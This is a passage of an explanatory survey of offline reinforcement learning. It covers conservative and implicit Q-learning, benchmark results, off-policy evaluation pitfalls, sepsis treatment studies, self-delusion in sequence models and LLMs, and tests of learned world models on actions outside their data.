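The second remedy is to lower the estimated values of unlogged actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the learner favours and raises those of logged actions. This is a practical method related to the pessimism penalties in the previous section.

The third approach never evaluates unlogged actions during training. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the maximum value over all actions with an estimate close to the value of the best logged action, by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose that in some state the log contains two actions equally often, one worth 0 and the other worth 1. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, the best estimate V minimises $0.9(1-V)^2+0.1V^2$, which gives V = 0.9, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary average.

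Like the pessimism penalties, these remedies make the policy depend less on unlogged actions without revealing what those actions would do.

### Benchmark scores

Researchers usually compare these methods on simulated robots. They train each method on a log, then run the resulting policy in the simulator and measure its actual reward. For years the standard collection of logs was D4RL, where a score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

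The remedies help most when the log contains a lot of bad behaviour. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares methods on a log recorded while a hopping robot was still learning. Imitation scored 18, TD3+BC 59, IQL 82 and CQL 95. On a log from a walking robot that included expert data, imitation scored 107.5 and CQL 98.7. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that imitation generally beats CQL when the learner sees camera images instead of exact positions.

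*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many published scores depend on hidden experiments, because researchers often try many settings in the simulator and report the best, although the method is supposed to learn from the log alone. The paper therefore compares ten methods on nine D4RL datasets and counts every trial run used for tuning. No method was consistently best. ReBRAC scored highest on five datasets for at least some number of trials, and IQL on four. More trials sometimes led to a worse choice of policy at first, because some policies had a poor average but an occasional excellent run.

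*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) considers D4RL saturated since 2024, and much recent work uses a harder benchmark, *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), which has 85 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and drawing. Many tasks require the learner to combine parts of different log entries. For example, the log may show a robot arm moving one object at a time, while the task is to move two in a row. In the original tasks, the learner must reach a given goal, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes versions with ordinary rewards.

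*Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports these average scores on four tasks with a robot arm and two cubes:

| Task | IQL | FQL | Value Flows | ReBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 61 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 76 | 82 |
| 3 | 0 | 22 | 73 | 93 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

ReBF is the paper's own method. The three newer methods use flow models, networks that can represent complicated probability distributions. Methods have clearly improved a lot since IQL, but the ReBF scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run. Someone with only the log could not identify that checkpoint, because doing so requires test runs in the simulator.

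Imitation can still get the highest score on the new benchmark. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods in a large maze, where FBC, a form of imitation, scored 71. The next best method scored 50, and IQL scored 34. But on a task in another environment, FBC scored 13, while a method that learns values scored 87.

### Failures in new states

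Much of this research tried to improve value estimates. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues argued that the weak point is often something else. They compared ways of turning the same value estimates into a policy, in more than 15,000 training runs.

AWR, a common way to turn estimated values into a policy, copies logged actions and gives more weight to the better ones. Another method, DDPG+BC, moves the policy directly towards actions with higher estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the logged actions. DDPG+BC did at least as well as AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a log of a simulated walker's exploration, it scored 191 and AWR scored 99, both using values learned by IQL. AWR can only produce actions within the range of the logged ones, while DDPG+BC can go a little beyond them. Some extrapolation can therefore be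 useful if the learner keeps it small.

Park and colleagues then let trained agents continue learning in the simulator and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the agents became more accurate in the states they reached themselves, but their accuracy did not change in states from the log, including ones held back from training. This suggests that the agents had already learned most of what they could about the logged states and failed because their own actions led them to unfamiliar ones.

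This is consistent with the earlier experiments, because Park and colleagues studied methods that already avoid unlogged actions when learning values. Once a method controls the error from unlogged actions, unfamiliar states become the larger problem. Logs from noisier experts, which cover more states, generally produced better policies even though the logged actions were worse. Adjusting each action toward higher estimated value during use also helped in many tasks. But as Park and colleagues acknowledge, nothing can guarantee good behaviour in new states without further assumptions or data.

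Their advice never to use AWR now looks too strong. Jackson and colleagues combined AWR's weighting with ReBRAC's direct maximisation, and the combination beat ReBRAC on six of the nine datasets and IQL on seven, regardless of the number of tuning trials.

### Estimating an untried policy's value from a log

Outside a simulator, it may be too dangerous or expensive to run a policy just to see how good it is. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates its value from the log instead. The best-known method reweights the logged cases so that they resemble what the new policy would have produced. If b(a | s) is the probability with which the doctors chose action a in state s, and π(a | s) is the new policy's probability, each patient's outcome gets the weight

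$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

with one factor for each decision about that patient. The average of weight times outcome is correct in expectation if the doctors' probabilities are known, the log leaves out no common causes, and the doctors sometimes took every action the new policy might take.

Suppose doctors give drug B to 10% of patients and drug A to the rest, while the new policy would give B to 90%. A patient who got B has a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a patient who got A has a weight of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Out of 100 patients, the ten who got B therefore account for 90% of the total weight.

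With five such decisions per patient, the method breaks down. A patient who got B all five times has a weight of $9^5$ = 59,049. Such patients should carry 59% of the total weight, but only one patient in 100,000 gets B every time, so a log of 10,000 patients has a 90% chance of containing none. If the log does contain one and that patient survives, this single case adds 5.9 to the estimated survival rate, which should not exceed 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate from exceeding 1, but that one patient then carries about 93% of the weight.

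*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that reweighting can also make a terrible policy look good. Suppose 80 patients are mildly ill and 4 of them die, while 20 are critically ill and 10 of them die. Doctors treat all the critical patients. If a policy treats mild cases as the doctors do but never treats critical ones, reweighting gives all 20 critical patients a weight of zero. The policy's estimated death rate is then 4 in 80, or 5%, compared with the doctors' 14%, because the log doesn't include the deaths it would cause by leaving critical patients untreated.

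Another approach is to learn the new policy's values from the log with Q-learning-style updates, but this brings back extrapolation error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) used this approach to compare policies for a warehouse. CQL's estimated long-term value was 23% above the baseline, and BCQ's was 10% above it. But CQL's average immediate reward was 114% below the baseline, and its five training runs ranged from +17% to −226%. BCQ's average immediate reward was about the same as the baseline. CQL may have given up immediate reward for later gains, or the evaluation may have overestimated those gains, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimates alone.

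### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has become the main medical test case. If it progresses to septic shock, fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure, so doctors add drugs called vasopressors. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Intensive care units also record a lot of data, so the problem seems well suited to learning from logs.

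In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records to recommend doses of fluid and vasopressor. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommendations.

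This pattern could arise even if the doses made no difference. Suppose doctors give typical doses to stable patients, of whom 10% die, and unusual doses to deteriorating patients, of whom 50% die. If a system recommends typical doses, patients who received the dose it recommends will then survive more often than those who did not.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues (2019) set out questions to ask about such studies. Did the algorithm have all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients does the estimate effectively depend on, given that most have a weight near zero? Will the system behave sensibly with future patients? The second question matters because a database with thousands of patients may contain only a few who received the sequence of treatments under evaluation.

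*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that patient records do not label cases in which doctors withdraw vasopressors because the patient has moved to end-of-life comfort care. Such withdrawals are common, although guidelines recommend raising the dose when blood pressure is too low. A model trained on these records may learn that reducing vasopressors is normal treatment for a very sick patient. The usual check does not detect this error because it measures how closely the model reproduces the recorded doses, and the dangerous pattern is in the records.

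*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests one learning method on simulated robots and sepsis records. The robots' scores measure how well the learned policies perform. No one can run a policy on the sepsis patients in the records, so the measures there include how often its choices match the doctors'. A high match rate is reassuring if the doctors did well, but a policy can improve on their treatment only where its choices differ from theirs.

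Recent studies have larger datasets but the same difficulty. The OVISS study of 2025 used records of more than 14,000 patients to train a model to decide when to start vasopressin, one of the vasopressors. It projected that following the model would reduce the odds of death by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 27%. *ABC'S of AI*, an appraisal of the study, reports that a hidden factor could account for the whole effect if it were linked to both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. For comparison, frailty raised the chance of treatment fourfold in the earlier example of a drug that doctors gave mainly to frail patients. The confidence interval does not include uncertainty about hidden factors.

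In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a CQL model on one intensive care database and validated it on another. Testing on a second database can show whether a result depends on one set of hospitals, but it cannot rule out a hidden cause that affects doctors' decisions in both.

### Testing treatments on new patients

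According to a trial description on Syfrah, the developers of the AI Clinician first tested it in "shadow mode", where off-duty doctors reviewed the recommendations it made from real patients' data. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* (2023) lists 64 planned participants and an unknown status, and was last updated in February 2023. A study of that size could show how doctors respond to the advice and expose obvious errors, but it could not reliably measure a difference in survival.

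Randomised trials can measure such differences because chance, not the patient's condition, determines the treatment. The trial in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* assigns hospitals to start vasopressin either early, when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or late, when it reaches 0.4. OVISS used records to study a similar question, but the trial does not test the OVISS model. Another trial, PRECISE, tests an algorithm's advice. *Development to implementation to evaluation* describes the algorithm, which uses vital signs to identify patients who may benefit from a different type of fluid. In one of the trial's two arms, an alert prompts doctors to switch.

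A trial like this compares only a few strategies, while the sepsis policies in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* choose repeatedly among 25 combinations of doses. Randomising patients between an entire policy and usual care would show which leads to better survival on average, but not which of the policy's many unusual doses helped and which did harm.

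## Tests of learned models on actions outside their data

In a simulator, a game or a laboratory, researchers can often take an action that is missing from a model's data and compare the result with the model's prediction. They have done this with sequence models, which predict the next symbol in a record, and with world models, which predict what follows from a given state and action. They cannot do it for a past medical treatment, because they cannot go back and give the patient a different drug.

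### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model trained on records of an expert can act by doing whatever it predicts the expert would do next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* how this can go wrong. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on these records learns that opening a box always leads to a prize. When the model picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if it had the expert's knowledge of the boxes.

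Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. In a longer example, the best of five levers pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At first, the model gives each lever a probability of 1/5 of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 1 and gets nothing. If it treats this pull like one of the expert's, its probability that lever 1 is best becomes

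$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25+4\times0.1\times0.75}=\frac13 .$$

The failure has made the model more confident in lever 1, because the pull multiplies the odds on that lever by six, while the missing reward only divides them by three. After five failures in a row, the probability for lever 1 is 89%.

The correction is to leave out the factors 0.6 and 0.1, because the model chose the lever without knowing which was best. This is called treating the action as an *intervention*, and it gives

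$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4\times0.75}=\frac1{13}.$$

After five failures, the probability is then 0.1%. The joint mixture and the action-conditional mixture differ in the same way.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds each time. Without the correction, the model settled on the best lever in one run and mostly pulled bad levers in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times and collected five rewards in total. The correction makes the model's behaviour a form of Thompson sampling, and with it the model was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of all three runs.

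A network can learn this correction if an expert is available during training. The network acts, the expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation, and training moves the network's prediction towards the expert's answer. A fixed record can't replace the expert, because it doesn't show what would have happened after an action other than the recorded one. Another record that begins with the network's action may come from an expert who knew something different. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) cites later proofs consistent with this. They show that sequence models that learn while acting can eventually match an expert with private information, while methods that learn from others' behaviour can come to rely on misleading features.

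The delusion matters little when observations reveal the hidden facts. If the boxes were transparent, the model's observations would show where the prize is before it chose, and its own choice would provide no further evidence.

### Language models that read their own output

A language model that continues a conversation treats its earlier replies as part of the text to continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that keeps repeating that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it.

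Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether real models are influenced by their own past mistakes. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and checked whether it added correctly at turn 100, whatever total it started from. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were, even those with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong.

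These results fit Ortega and colleagues' account if a model treats its own mistakes as evidence that a careless writer produced the text, but the experiment does not show that this is the cause. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models resist the effect because their training rewards success instead of likely continuations, or because their earlier reasoning is no longer in their context.

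Experiments with levers are closer to Ortega and colleagues' example. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) gave models a history of random choices in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. The more often the action appeared, the more likely the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was to choose it again, even if its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version didn't do this, but it tended to pick the best action it had already tried, so it could miss a better one.

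*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) offered models two equally good options. The models almost always chose the same one first, and early wins made them stick with it. This is weaker evidence of self-delusion, because a model that simply preferred one label would behave similarly, and sticking with either option did not lower the expected reward.

### Networks that approximate Solomonoff induction

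No program can compute M, but a network can learn from the output of random programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran random programs in a seven-instruction language, stopped each after 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict up to 256 symbols of output. They proved that a network with enough capacity, trained perfectly on unlimited data of this kind, would converge to M_norm as the limits on the programs grew.

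Larger networks predicted better. For a simpler family of random sources, researchers can calculate the best possible predictions, and the largest Transformer, a network of the type behind most language models, matched them. Transformers trained on program outputs also did slightly better on other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But Transformers failed to generalise to sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The LSTM, an older type of network, did better at this length on the simpler sources.

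Most of these tests used new sequences from the same generators, so each history affected the score in proportion to how often the generators produced it. Training used 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. If the generator produces a certain history with probability $2^{-40}$, the chance that it appeared in training is about 0.006%. The network's prediction after that history could be badly wrong without visibly affecting its score.

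Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove how large such errors can be. They start with a network whose total expected loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's. After a history that has probability q under the mixture, they replace the network's next N predictions along one continuation with 50/50 predictions. This adds at most qN bits to the expected loss, which is small when the history is rare enough. But in a deterministic environment that always produces this history and continuation, each of the N predictions adds 1/2 to the total squared error.

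If η is 0.001 and q is $2^{-20}$, N can be 1,048, which gives the network a total error of 524. The exact mixture's total error in an environment with weight $2^{-20}$ is at most about 13.9. The network's extra error, averaged over all environments with their training weights, is still at most 0.0007, so a very low average error doesn't rule out large errors in a rare environment.

Li and Teng also show that adding training data from a rare family of environments limits the damage from imperfect training. If the family makes up a share λ of the training data, the part of the bound due to imperfect training is proportional to η/λ, however rare the family was originally. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1%, this ratio is 0.1, compared with 1,049 for a single environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$.

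This remedy works only for histories that some environment in the training data produces. Even a perfect copy of M would not establish what follows a run of zeros and then a 1, because different universal predictors assign different probabilities to the next symbol.

### Detours in a learned map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested how networks continue a route after a turn they did not generate. They trained Transformers to give directions between places in Manhattan, using three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and random walks. During the test, they sometimes replaced the network's next turn with a random legal one, called a detour, and let the network continue. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid, by the probability of a detour at each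 turn.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of routes have no detour. The first network's success rate was barely higher, at 69%, which suggests that a single detour usually made it fail.

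More data alone didn't help with detours. The network trained on noisy shortest paths was larger and had 14 times as many symbols in its training data as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it did no better. The third network's training data consisted of random walks, which include turns that no sensible driver would take, so the data showed what follows those turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on random games played almost perfectly.

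The network trained on random walks handled detours because its data covered them, but it had not learned the street map. When two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, it allowed the same continuations only half of the time. A map reconstructed from its directions contained streets with impossible orientations. When detours occurred at a rate of 75% and each was the turn the network considered least likely, its success rate fell to 51%.

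These failures are consistent with the theorem that generally competent agents must contain accurate world models, because the networks were competent only at some kinds of route.

### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model that learns the law behind its data can make correct predictions about cases the data don't cover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a law in a network trained on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. The network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The team then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described the forces it predicted.

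Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions did not follow this law. For one group of solar systems, the formula that best fit its predictions was a cosine of a cosine that depended on only one of the masses, and the formula was different for every group. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

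The same paper tested networks that almost always predicted legal Othello moves. When the networks had to reproduce the board, their boards often had pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. Such a network has kept the information it needs to predict the next move, but two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later.

These experiments tested how the networks adapted to new tasks. They did not test whether the networks could predict where a planet would go if its course were changed, but anyone who used the network's force formulas to predict this would get the wrong answer. Building the right structure into a model can help. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation from a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion. Such success depends on the designers knowing which structure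 the new cases share with the old ones.

### What would have happened this time

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes what usually happens after an action from what would have happened in a particular episode if a different action had been taken under the same hidden circumstances.

In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), an agent steers through currents it can't see. Suppose a model predicts that heading north will take the agent 10 km north, but the agent also drifts 3 km east. The model's ordinary prediction for heading east is 10 km east, because the model averages over all possible currents. To estimate where the agent would have ended up if it had headed east, the paper's method adds the observed drift, which gives 13 km east. The method assumes that a change of heading alters the outcome by the same amount whatever the current.

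The data cannot confirm this assumption. *WhatIf* (2026) proves that two models can give the same distribution of outcomes for every action and still differ on individual episodes. Let U be a random disturbance that is as likely to take any value as its negative. In one model, the outcome is U after either action. In the other, it is U after the first action and −U after the second. Each action then has the same distribution of outcomes in both models.

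Suppose we take the first action and observe 3. The second action would have given 3 in one world and −3 in the other. Adding the observed disturbance to the average effect predicts 3 in both worlds, which is right in one and off by 6 in the other. More experiments won't help if each allows only one action.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses a simulator to test models that predict traffic. It runs a scene with one action, reruns it with a different action and the same hidden circumstances, and compares the second result with the model's prediction. Current driving models receive only the new action and the events before it. Without using what the original run revealed about the other drivers, they predict a typical future rather than the one that would have followed in that scene.

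*Kairos* (2026) proposes a similar test as future work. A robot would try several actions from the same starting state, and the test would check whether a model predicts each result and ranks the actions correctly.

A small average error can be misleading in such tests if actions have little visible effect. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) examined a world model in a simple two-dimensional environment. Many changes of action barely changed what the model could observe. Where the difference was visible, the model predicted too small a difference. The paper did not test whether the predicted changes went in the right direction or whether better predictions would improve an agent's decisions.

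### Errors from hidden causes and long forecasts

A model that learns only from observing others' actions may be unable to learn even what usually follows an action. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, consider agents that work with several connected systems. Suppose that in an online shop's records, a shipment usually follows a change in the payment record because a hidden event causes both. An agent that learns from these records may wrongly expect a shipment when it makes that change itself. As in the example of the drug for frail patients, more records of the same kind don't remove the error.

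In the simplest case that Song and Cai analyse, the minimum squared error from this bias is proportional to the square of the hidden cause's strength. They confirmed in simulations that the error occurs and compounds as forecasts reach further ahead.

The method learns causal links by checking what follows when an agent changes something. Suppose there are ten real links and each check has a 10% chance of both making the relevant change and detecting its effect. Then 53 checks per link are enough to find all ten with at least 95% probability. If the agent never makes one of the changes, no number of checks is enough. The theorem doesn't limit how many false links the method also accepts.

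Small errors that have no hidden cause also accumulate over long forecasts. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and never recovers from a mistake, the chance that every step is right falls below one half after 69 steps. With a probability of 0.999, this takes 693 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this formula for language models but find that real accuracy per step falls as a task continues, so the calculation can be too optimistic.

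### Testing robots in generated video

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team adapted Veo, a model that generates video, to show what a two-armed robot's cameras would see after a series of movements (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). The team used this learned simulator to compare policies for controlling the robot. A policy chooses movements from the generated images, and the model generates the next images in response. The team ran eight policies on five tasks in the simulator and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

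In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least and the unfamiliar objects most. The predicted and real success rates for the different changes had a correlation of 0.86.

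The team also measured the simulator's errors in ranking the kinds of change. For each kind, they found the others that the simulator had put in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged six percentage points. The simulator was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly on them.

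The simulator can therefore help to choose between policies, but the success rates it predicts are too low to show how often a particular policy will work. The results are also stronger evidence about new scenes than about new movements, because the policies' movements probably resembled ones in the model's data. The team had trained the video model further on a large set of robot recordings, and the policies had learned from human demonstrations on the same type of robot. The tests therefore don't show how well the model would predict the result of a movement unlike any in the recordings. Veo's general training on video may explain why it could depict unfamiliar toys and cloths.

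### Plans that exploit a model's errors

Unlike a policy under evaluation, a planner chooses actions by their predicted outcomes in the model, so its search tends to find the model's largest overestimates. In the earlier example of offline learning, where ten actions were all worth 0, the highest estimate averaged about 1.5. It would average about 3.2 with 1,000 such actions and about 4.9 with a million. A more thorough search therefore makes the forecast less accurate without improving the plan.

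Language agents can also plan by describing what they expect to happen. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in a simulated household and found that much of the benefit came from restating what the agent already knew. Better decisions after such planning are therefore weak evidence that the predictions were correct. The paper warns that an agent that trusts its own optimistic simulations may attempt actions that are impossible in the current situation, and recommends first checking with the environment or a stronger model whether an action is possible.

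One way to limit exploitation is to train several models on the same data and penalize plans on which they disagree. Suppose five models all give plan A a value of 5, but give plan B values of 2, 14, 6, 1 and 12. Plan B has the higher average, 7, but the standard deviation of its values is about 5.2. If the planner subtracts the standard deviation from each plan's average, plan B scores about 1.8 and plan A still scores 5, so the planner chooses A.

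This form of pessimism works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. The universal predictors $M_1$ and $M_0$ make opposite predictions about what follows a run of zeros and then a 1, so comparing them would show that neither prediction is reliable there. But networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way, and a hidden cause can produce the same error in all of them, in which case their agreement would make a bad plan look safe.

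Another way is to carry out some of the plans, add the results to the data and retrain the model. Fresh data helped the passive players in Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari experiments, although they learned values rather than planning with a world model. Such data correct overestimates more readily than underestimates, as with the agents that gave up on a good option, because the planner tries only the plans that look best.
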